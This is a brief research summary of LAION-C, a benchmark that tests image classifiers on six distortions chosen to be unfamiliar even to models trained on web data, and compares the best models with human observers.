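A model trained on web data may classify sketches well because it saw sketches in training. That doesn't matter to someone who only needs to classify sketches, but it matters for predicting how the model will handle a change nobody anticipated. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test models on six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web data. The distortions were hard for current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Exposure to the test distortions is therefore unlikely to explain all of these models' robustness. Because LAION-C compares finished models,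 it cannot show how much of the rest comes from architecture, model size or data augmentation.
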